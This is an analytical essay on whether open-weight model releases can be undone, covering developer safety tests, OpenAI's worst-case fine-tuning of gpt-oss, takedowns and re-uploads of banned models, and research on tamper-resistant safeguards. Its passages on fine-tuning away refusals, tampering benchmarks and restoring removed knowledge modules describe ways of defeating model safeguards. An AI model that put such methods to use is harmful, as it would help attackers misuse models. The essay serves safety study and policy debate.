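Google released Gemma, a pair of small models with 2 billion and 7 billion weights, in February 2024. Mesnard, Hardin and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma* that their "emphasis on safety stems from the irreversible nature of this release." They added that the harms of open models were not yet well defined and that nobody had established a framework for evaluating them. They also admitted that Google could not prevent malicious fine-tuning, although its terms of use prohibited it.

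Google released Gemma even though the release was irreversible, because people could already use larger and more capable systems. It expected Gemma to have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio", which is an argument from marginal risk. For more capable models, Google said it might test for longer, stagger the releases or provide access in other ways. It therefore treated irreversibility as a reason to take more precautions with more capable models.

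Google's tests of Gemma did not match its main worry. It filtered the training data, checked whether the model had memorised personal information, and measured toxicity, bias and truthfulness on standard benchmarks. People inside the company also tried to provoke harmful answers. OpenAI's researchers later wrote that the assessments published for Gemma and Llama 3 had a "key flaw" because they covered only the models as released, whereas a determined attacker would modify them first.

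### Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which it called the first open model at the frontier. Meta's *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024) reports tests of whether the model would help people plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks more than the internet would. The tests covered several stages of an attack, and outside experts reviewed the plans. Meta found no "meaningful uplift". It did not mention irreversibility, and it did not say how much uplift would have been meaningful or what it would have done if it had found that much.

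In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), its set of cybersecurity tests, Meta found that Llama 3 did not make human attackers significantly more successful than the open web did. It still recommended that cloud companies hosting the model run Llama Guard 3, a filter that can log and block requests for help with attacks. The filter restores some of the control that Meta gave up by publishing the weights, but only where the host chooses to use it.

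The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, its reasoning model, in January 2025 under a licence that let anyone modify and sell it. Its paper focused on how the company trained the model to reason. It mentioned a final stage of training for helpfulness and harmlessness but included no tests of whether R1 could help with weapons or cyberattacks. A revised version appeared in the journal *Nature* that September, eight months after people began downloading the weights, with a safety evaluation and a warning that fine-tuning could undo a public model's protections.

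### Meta's framework and its change of tone

In early 2025, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* set out when the company would hold a model back. The framework starts from a list of catastrophic outcomes, such as an attack with a biological weapon. For each one, Meta works out how an attacker might cause it and which capabilities an AI model would have to supply. According to *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop* in Tom's Guide, if a model poses a high risk, Meta limits access inside the company and does not release it until safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. If the risk is critical and Meta can't reduce it, the company stops development and restricts the model to a few experts.

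Meta can't recall a model's weights once it releases them, so it makes sense to decide beforehand whether the model is too dangerous, but its thresholds may be hard to reach. Meta counts a model as dangerous only to the extent that it would "uniquely enable" an attack. If another developer has already published a model that helps with an attack, a Meta model with the same ability may not meet that test. The safeguards also have to work after publication, so Meta could not rely on a filter that users can choose not to run.

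Outsiders can't tell how strictly Meta applies these rules. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta published no assessment of its most advanced open-weight models under its own framework when it released them that spring. Meta did not promise in the framework to publish one.

Meta's public position also shifted. In July 2024 it wanted open access to become the industry standard. A year later Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). He still wanted to share the benefits as widely as possible. The remark committed Meta to nothing specific, but it moved the company closer to Seger and colleagues, who wanted developers to decide model by model.

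### OpenAI delays gpt-oss

In early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed, according to Willison's copy of the exchange. OpenAI had not published an open-weight language model since GPT-2, and by then Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were attracting users around the world with open models.

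OpenAI planned to release its open-weight model in early summer, then postponed it. On July 11, a week before the new launch date, Altman announced another delay and did not set a new date. Phillips reported in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek* that Altman wanted time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". Gizmodo quoted his reason: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." Aidan Clark, who led the research, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated," according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Deprecating a model means retiring it, as OpenAI regularly does with its hosted models.

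OpenAI's delay put the argument from option value into practice. The delay did little harm, since the model came out on August 5, less than four weeks later. OpenAI did not disclose what it learned in those weeks, or whether any result would have led it to cancel the release.

In the model card, OpenAI warned that it would be unable to add protections "or to revoke access" if attackers fine-tuned the model for harm. It therefore decided to test the versions that attackers might make as well as the one it planned to publish.

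### Training the model for harm before release

Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker who could improve gpt-oss-120b but could not build an equivalent model from scratch. The attacker had technical expertise, specialist data, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The researchers then played this role, using OpenAI's best training methods.

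They wanted to know whether the altered model would reach "High" capability under OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI was already treating its hosted product ChatGPT Agent as High. It had judged o3, another hosted model, to be below that level, so o3 served as a point of comparison.

The team made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused a request and checked that it had kept its general abilities. They trained the biology version further on specialist material and on searching the web. They trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. OpenAI did not publish either version.

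For comparison they used o3 and three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On biology the altered gpt-oss did as follows:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
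| Long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
| Four outside tests run with SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |

The cybersecurity training achieved little. On professional-level challenges, the altered model scored three percentage points below o3. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a copy of software for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention. OpenAI also ran five simulated attacks on small networks, and no model completed any of them unaided.

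OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training. Wallace and colleagues called the added risk small but acknowledged that the release might contribute some new biological capability.

That second judgment depended partly on timing. When OpenAI began testing, its main open-weight comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally did better. During the tests, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI found both competitive with its altered model, so gpt-oss no longer looked like a significant advance. Two irreversible releases by other companies had made a third easier to justify. Wallace and colleagues saw that risk could build up this way and urged developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

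The researchers did not train the Chinese models for harm, so they compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with rivals that could have been made more dangerous. The real difference in risk was therefore probably smaller than the scores suggest.

### What outside reviewers objected to

OpenAI showed an early draft of the study to SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. In response, it trained the model on more material about faulty laboratory procedures, created TroubleshootingBench and measured refusals separately from lack of ability.

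METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations and was satisfied with OpenAI's response to most of its urgent ones. Its remaining objection concerned the threshold for classifying a model as High. OpenAI's o3 already scored above the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so performance on that test seemed especially important to the classification. METR asked what scores would meet the threshold. OpenAI replied that it reaches such decisions through a holistic process, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not say what they were or how it had chosen them.

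This objection is serious. OpenAI may well have fixed its thresholds before seeing the results, but nobody outside the company can check, and a mistake about the thresholds would affect every copy already downloaded.

OpenAI also turned down an urgent suggestion that bore directly on marginal risk. A reviewer wanted it to count a hosted model's refusals as failures, to show how much an open model without refusals would add. OpenAI answered that the comparison would reveal little because hosted models rarely refuse its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. That is a fair point about the questions, but it also means the tests could not measure one of the main advantages open weights give an attacker, which is a model that does not refuse dangerous requests.

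The review had limits. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. It first gave the reviewers drafts and transcripts from experiments on a different model, o4-mini. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one passage about an unpublished draft, though it says its conclusions did not change. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

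METR also notes that OpenAI's threat model left out some ways gpt-oss could become more dangerous. A biology start-up with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined might retrain the model extensively for legitimate work and publish the result, which someone else might then misuse. OpenAI did not ask the reviewers to consider such a case.

Irreversibility makes that omission matter more, because the weights will still be available when training methods are better and computing is cheaper. Wallace and colleagues concede that they used fairly small datasets and simple tools and may have underestimated what the model could do. Many of its failures in the hacking tests came from poor time management or from abandoning promising approaches too early, and better software around the model might correct some of these. The study therefore estimates the worst that a skilled attacker could have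 done with the model in August 2025, not the worst that anyone will ever do with it. However, later attackers will also have newer models and may have no reason to work on this one.

A model that falls short of a threshold can still be close to it, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* presents the biology results as more worrying than OpenAI did. It stresses that on practical knowledge, the best models, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts.

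Despite these faults, OpenAI's study remains the most thorough attempt by any of these developers to act on irreversibility. OpenAI tried to find out how much damage could result from malicious fine-tuning, which Google had admitted it could not prevent.

### Kimi K3 and the limits of reassurance

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Within a day of its launch on July 16, 2026, it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known web programming ranking, according to The Wire China. The next day President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source."

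Moonshot hosted the model before the planned release of its weights. Whatever its reasons, this gave the British and American institutes time to publish their cyber assessment while the company could still withhold the weights. OpenAI had published its evidence on gpt-oss together with the weights.

The comparison with gpt-oss also shows how quickly a cautious developer's job has become harder. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that no model it tested, open or closed, completed even its easy network attacks unaided. Less than a year later Kimi K3 completed the institutes' 32-step attack, though on a different simulated network. The results of OpenAI's worst-case test were reassuring partly because gpt-oss was not very good at hacking, and a developer that ran the same test on a model like Kimi K3 might find the results alarming.

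Testing a model might also give no clear answer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The same month, David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

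### The release documents compared

The table covers what each developer published about its own model, up to gpt-oss. Worst-case testing here means testing a version of the model that the developer fine-tuned for harm.

| Release | Irreversibility acknowledged | Worst-case testing | Threshold for withholding the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Not in its release strategy | No, but over 350 people tried to provoke harmful answers | None stated |
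| Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023) | No | No | None stated |
| Gemma (February 2024) | Yes, as the reason for its emphasis on safety | No | None stated |
| Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Not in its safety statement | No, but Meta compared the model's help to attackers with the internet's | "Meaningful uplift", which Meta did not define |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Not in the original paper | No | None stated |
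| gpt-oss (August 2025) | Yes, in the model card and as the reason for a delay | Yes, for biology and cybersecurity | "High" capability, defined in words but without published scores |

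## Whether released weights can be withdrawn or repaired in practice

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how harmful fine-tuning could make it, because it expected to be unable to withdraw or repair the model afterwards. Other developers and hosting sites have tried to withdraw public models, and researchers have looked for safeguards that last without repair. Their results test the first premise of the case for caution, that a developer cannot undo a release.

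### Two withdrawn models

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and deleted it within hours because they had missed a required test for abusive or offensive output. By then several people had downloaded the weights and uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

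OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, had put the largest version of WizardLM-2 online just before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* explains that the company kept offering the model under a generic name. Microsoft withdrew the model because it had skipped a test, not because it had found a danger, so there may have been little at stake. But if the test had revealed something serious, Microsoft could not have recalled the model, even after only a few hours online.

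The second case involved Stable Diffusion 1.5, a much more popular model. The company Runway had trained this image generator on a dataset in which Stanford researchers later found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse. In August 2024 the model disappeared from Hugging Face. It had been downloaded there more than six million times in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hugging Face said it had not removed the model and referred questions to Runway, which did not answer them.

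When the page disappeared, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, was still offering Stable Diffusion 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it. Hugging Face also came to host another copy. In the forum thread *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user could not download the model from its old address, and a reply pointed them to a second Hugging Face page with the same content.

It is hard to tell whether the removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5 reduced its use, because download counts leave out the copies people already had. DeepInfra, which runs models for customers, replaced it with a newer model "due to low usage". This is weak evidence that the removal worked, since customers may have preferred newer image generators.

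### Bans on a whole category of model

Hosting sites have also removed models in bulk. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, which users had used to create sexual images without consent. It gave uploaders a short warning before deleting at least 50,000 of them, and users organised to save copies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face under uninformative names. If the true totals were close to these minimums, about a tenth of the deleted models were still available there.

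Hugging Face could have deleted these copies, but it acted slowly. After Transformer sent the company a list of offending models, it removed only some of them (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). Others stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025). The ban might have achieved more if the two sites had enforced the same rule on the same day.

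In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied this kind of copying on a larger scale. On eight sites, they found 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for purposes the major sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content. One archive listed 8,318 of these models, including 997 that Civitai had removed.

The archive depended heavily on a few people and companies. It mostly linked to files stored elsewhere. About a quarter of its models had copies on Hugging Face, uploaded by only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could have made many of these models harder to get by closing those accounts. Their owners could have opened new accounts, but they would have had to upload everything again.

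Copies of language models are just as persistent. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training. Other users had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, so deleting the original would leave the copies in place. But the study also found that application developers mostly chose models that were easy to install, and that the total number available mattered less. Takedowns may therefore reduce casual use by making models less convenient to obtain.

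### Large models and the companies that run them

A takedown has more effect on a model that few people can run themselves. At half a byte per weight, a common degree of compression, a model with 8 billion weights needs about 4 GB of memory, which many laptops have. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would need about 1,400 GB, or at least eighteen data-centre chips with 80 GB each, not counting the extra memory the model uses while running.

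Anyone with enough storage can keep a copy of Kimi K3, but most people who want to use it have to go through a company that runs it. If that company drops the model, its customers lose access much as they would with a hosted-only model. When DeepInfra dropped Stable Diffusion 1.5, it redirected customers' requests to a replacement model, so their programs kept working.

Running a model and distributing it are separate services, and a company can stop one without stopping the other. Civitai once announced that its image generator would stop running several Stability AI models and 563 others derived from them, but it left the derived models available for download. People with a suitable home computer could keep using those models. If the models had needed a data centre, the same decision would have cut off most users.

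Control through hosts has gaps. OctoAI kept WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it, and a host in another country may ignore a request that an American one would accept. Customers can also rent bare machines and install the model themselves, and the machines' owner may not know what is running on them. This control weakens as hardware gets cheaper. Many altered models already need no host, since 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' data had between 3 and 8 billion weights, a size that suits consumer machines.

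### Licences that reserve a right to restrict use

Some developers have claimed a right to intervene after release. Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, in which the licensor reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", use that breaks the licence. Users also agree to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Google reserved a similar right in its original terms for Gemma.

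Nothing in the weights enforces these terms, so Google cannot switch off a copy of Gemma on somebody's laptop. A developer can block use on a service it runs, or ask another host to do so. Otherwise it has to find the person breaking the licence and threaten to sue. That may work against a company with a reputation and assets, but it rarely works against an anonymous fraudster.

The legal claim may also be weak. Meta relied on copyright in its takedown notices for LLaMA, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a training program produces them rather than a person. Many developers don't claim a right to withdraw permission. OpenAI, for example, published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants irrevocable rights to anyone who follows its terms.

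Lawmakers could instead make developers responsible for preventing harmful changes to their models. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, considers this technically infeasible because users run the models on their own premises.

### Repair by update

A developer that can't withdraw a faulty model can publish a better one and hope that people switch. Stability AI tried this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022. It removed sexual images from the training data to prevent people from generating sexual images of children, which a model trained on images of both nudity and children can produce. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* described the angry reaction from some users. Nearly two years later, the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most downloaded image generator on Hugging Face.

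Some of those users wanted sexual images, and others probably thought the older model made better pictures or worked with more of their tools. A safer version replaces an older one only if users prefer it. Optional filters also work only if people choose to use them. Wang and colleagues found the standard safety filter for such image models in only 45 of the models they collected, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off.

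Since developers can't count on updates, researchers have tried three main approaches to building safeguards that will still work years after release, whatever users do to the model.

### Training a model to resist tampering

The most direct approach is to make a model's refusals harder to remove. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for harm, then adjusts the weights so the attack makes less progress. Other versions disrupt the internal patterns a model uses to produce harmful answers. The developer hopes attackers will either give up or damage the model so badly that it is no longer useful.

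So far these defences have performed much worse in independent tests than in their inventors' own. Casper and colleagues found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, whereas the best defences have withstood several hundred in outside tests.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, ran the broadest comparison. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five that researchers had hardened against tampering. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model answered dangerous requests. Every model, hardened or not, was rated above 0.74 under at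 least one kind of tampering.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel accept that all such safeguards have problems but think it far too early to dismiss them. Better versions may well appear, but even a defence that stops 99% of attackers may still fail if the remaining 1% publish their altered copies.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

In data filtering, the developer removes dangerous material, such as text on how to make a pathogen, from the training data before training the model. Because the model never learned the subject, an attacker has to teach it, which takes more data and computing power than removing the model's refusals.

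The best-known result comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered biological-threat material out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text on such threats, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Filtering also seems to work better on larger models. For *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As model size increased, the filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the excluded subjects but stayed close on everything else. The largest model is still hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.

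The filter has to recognise dangerous text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a trade-off between a lenient filter, which lets the model learn some of the dangerous material, and a strict one, which deprives it of useful knowledge. Roland and colleagues tested what happens when a developer has labelled only half of the training data. The filtered model predicted text on the excluded subjects as well as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through normal training, so the filter had very little effect.

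Filtering also can't stop a model from using information it is given later. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous material supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. Some dangerous subjects are also hard to separate from useful ones. A developer can remove papers on enhancing viruses and still have a good general assistant, but a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws already contains much of the knowledge an attacker needs.

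### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable part

In modular training, a newer variation on filtering, the developer keeps the dangerous material in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a separate group of weights. The developer can then delete that group before publishing the model and keep the complete version for vetted users such as vaccine researchers.

Roland and colleagues, most of them at the company AE Studio, worked with Anthropic on a method called GRAM. They added small modules to a model with 800 million weights, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Training on virology papers always updated the virology module but only sometimes updated the shared weights. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as well as filtering did, and one training run replaced five. With only half of the data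 labelled, GRAM did better than filtering, bringing the 85% figure down to 60%, though much of the knowledge remained.

The researchers tested whether an attacker could restore knowledge of a deleted subject by fine-tuning the models on about half a million tokens of text about it. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. The attack was several hundred times smaller than the largest one O'Brien and colleagues tried, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models. They also don't know how the method would interact with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. In its July 2026 statement on open weights, Anthropic nevertheless mentioned this research as a possible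 way to make them safer.

GRAM has to be used from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to existing models. Its method, REX, applies to mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. REX finds the experts that a model uses much more often for hazardous text than for general text. It copies these experts, trains the copies to take over the hazardous subject, and then removes the copies. A final round of training suppresses some of the remaining hazardous knowledge.

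They measured hazardous knowledge with a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The table shows the biology results for three models alongside those for RMU, an earlier method that tries to suppress knowledge without removing any part of the model.

| Model | Original score | REX, before and after further training | RMU, before and after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4%, then 42.8% | 44.1%, then 78.3% |
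| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6%, then 55.0% | 37.4%, then 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6%, then 41.3% | 29.2%, then 60.8% |

Before the further training, REX had also lowered the three models' scores on a broad knowledge test by 4 to 6 points, mostly in biology and health.

These are the best recent results on models of a practical size, but they don't show that REX would withstand an attacker. Jin and colleagues removed the hazardous experts only after the further training, so those experts absorbed much of what the model relearned. Someone who downloads the public version would start without those experts, and anything the model relearned would go into the remaining weights. Jin and colleagues also trained on ordinary instructions with the life sciences taken out, whereas an attacker would choose the most dangerous text available.

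Both modular methods leave the developer with a separate part of the model to protect. In the Qwen3.5 experiment, putting the removed experts back raised the biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%. If a developer published the safe version and somebody later leaked the missing part, anyone could reassemble the full model, and the developer could not recall the leaked part either.

### How much of the premise survives

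The first premise holds for anyone determined to keep a copy. For other users, release is partly reversible, and the earlier two-period example shows how much this could matter. The model in that example had a 10% chance of being dangerous. Publishing it immediately was worth 5, and waiting to learn whether it was dangerous was worth 9. Now suppose that if the published model proves dangerous, takedowns end half of all its use, both good and bad. Publishing immediately is then worth 12, which is more than waiting.

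In practice takedowns affect honest users most, because they obey licences and rarely search for banned copies. In an invented example, if takedowns ended 90% of the benefit but only 10% of the harm, publishing immediately would be worth 5.6, hardly more than with no takedowns. If the model were so large that hosts could prevent half of the harm, publishing immediately would be worth 11.6. The example illustrates why a fall in downloads is weak evidence of safety, and why a developer has a better case for relying on takedowns with a very large model than with a small one.

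Data filtering and modular training can make it less likely that a developer will want to undo a release, though they don't make a release reversible. In the same example, publishing immediately beat waiting once the chance of harm fell below about 7.1%, and a developer might bring it below that level by removing the most dangerous biology before release. This works only for dangers the developer has thought of. If people later discover that the model is dangerous in some other way, the developer will have neither filtered out the relevant knowledge nor put it in a removable part, and every existing copy will still have it.

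## Whether weights differ from published knowledge in what becomes permanent

Scientific papers are as hard to take back as model weights, since an author can retract a paper but can't make readers forget it. Supporters of open weights have compared weights with web pages and encryption code for this reason. If releasing weights is like any other kind of publication, it is unclear why developers should have to meet a safety standard that most scientists don't.

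How weights compare with published knowledge depends on how much a publication lets its readers do. A paper describes a result, but its readers have to supply the skill to use it. Someone who downloads a model may get some of that skill along with the file.

### What the plans for a bomb leave out

*Knowing Machines* (1996), by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, reprints a study of nuclear weapons that he and Graham Spinardi published in 1995. The study distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, can't explain how. Such skills die out if people stop practising them and teach nobody else.

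MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that designing nuclear weapons depends partly on tacit knowledge, and that the world could in this sense "uninvent" them. If every country stopped designing them for about two generations, the documents would survive, but engineers would have to reinvent the weapons rather than simply copy them.

Part of their evidence comes from the first bomb project. By early 1943 physicists had worked out the basic idea of an atomic bomb, and the first plans for the laboratory at Los Alamos provided for 43 people. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff. Practical problems such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles, and setting them off at almost exactly the same moment, had turned out to be much harder than expected.

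MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers among them said that even the best computer models left gaps that only experienced judgment could fill. A new designer took about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put everything into a secret textbook and found it impossible.

Other countries struggled to copy the bomb even with good instructions. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist and Soviet spy, supplied a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. Britain took five years, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Iraq later bought specialised furnaces, high-speed cameras and relevant software, but after about fifteen years it still had no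 bomb. An Israeli air raid had destroyed its reactor, and the country was short of skilled people.

### Objections to uninvention

This evidence shows that copying a weapon is hard, but not how much of the difficulty came from a lack of tacit knowledge. Most of these countries also had to produce their own uranium or plutonium, which took years. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and add that their interviewees may have stressed judgment because they wanted nuclear testing to continue. They also concede that engineers could learn some of the relevant skills in the nuclear power industry, and that simply knowing a bomb is possible would encourage people to try again. The first tests by other countries all seem to have worked, which is evidence against the view that the skill can hardly be passed on at all.

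In the Nth Country Experiment, which Nautilus describes, an American weapons laboratory asked three physicists with no knowledge of nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They designed a bomb but didn't have to build it, and most of the difficulties at Los Alamos had come from building the bomb.

Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, reaches a more modest conclusion than MacKenzie and Spinardi. A country without the right tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but is unlikely to have to give up. On this view, the delay gives other countries time to respond.

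Biology may offer less protection. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments exaggerate the need for tacit knowledge. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who had no formal expertise but carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes follow difficult instructions, though making an explosive differs from producing a virus.

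The need for skill can also shrink over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine that replaces that skill and train people to operate it.

### Skill stored in a file

Model weights can store skill in a similar way, and copying a file is much easier than manufacturing a machine. Nobody can fully explain how a large model's weights produce an answer, but people can still use the model. The skill doesn't fade if nobody uses it. If everyone who had trained gpt-oss forgot how they did it, the existing copies would still run. A long pause could therefore erode people's ability to train new models, but it would not uninvent a model whose weights people had kept.

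How much skill a weights file contains depends on the task. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) shows that a model can learn from experts' decisions and turn the underlying patterns into written steps for novices. Experts often can't describe their own reasoning, so a model may pass on know-how that was missing from the literature.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss on unpublished questions about parts of making biological weapons where missing know-how would hold someone back. Some answers were supposed to be known only to people who had tried the procedure themselves. All the models tested scored above 63%, which only the top fifth of biologists with doctorates would reach, but below the experts' consensus score of 80%. The questions were multiple-choice, so the answers could at least be put into words. The test shows that the models can correctly answer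 many questions about practical techniques, but it can't show whether a user could carry them out.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested that directly in a laboratory trial. Its novices received goals but no procedures, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Those with language models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. They were no more likely than the internet-only group to complete the main sequence of tasks, but a higher proportion reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. However, the models often gave them the wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because it let them watch someone do the work.

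METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The novices had access to models of roughly that generation, so excellent answers evidently did not make up for their lack of practice. Newer models may narrow the gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask better questions and notice bad answers. The trial found no clear sign of this, but few of its participants had much experience.

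Computer attacks are different because a model can carry out the work, not only describe it. When Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network, nobody had to know how to do each step. Some biological work is also moving onto computers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can increasingly carry out parts of the design process on their own, including work with specialised biological software. People still do most of the laboratory work that follows.

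### What the file still lacks

Running a model's weights requires electricity and suitable hardware, which for the largest models means data-centre chips. An attacker who wants to make a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and somewhere to work. MacKenzie and Spinardi regard control of uranium and plutonium as the main barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI, but a much weaker barrier, because ordinary businesses use the same chips.

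Having the weights also doesn't enable someone to train a better successor. That takes data, computing power and people who know how to run a large training project, and much of their knowledge may be tacit too. Developers often keep the data private. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company, attributed large gains in its new system partly to data it had not released. Someone who downloaded such a system's weights could use what it had learned, but would not have the data to repeat the training.

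A group that downloads the best model of 2026 can keep it permanently, fine-tune it, and give it better tools. But without the means to train new models, the group does not get the best model of 2030.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Permanent knowledge does little harm if defenders can make it useless. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing research would help people prevent misuse more than it would help them commit it. The paper considers only this effect on security, not the other benefits of publication.

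Publication helps attackers less if they would have discovered the result anyway or can't use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. A new idea may be most useful to a skilled team that had nearly found it, and code to people who couldn't have written it. Weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train the model, which for gpt-oss-120b means almost everyone.

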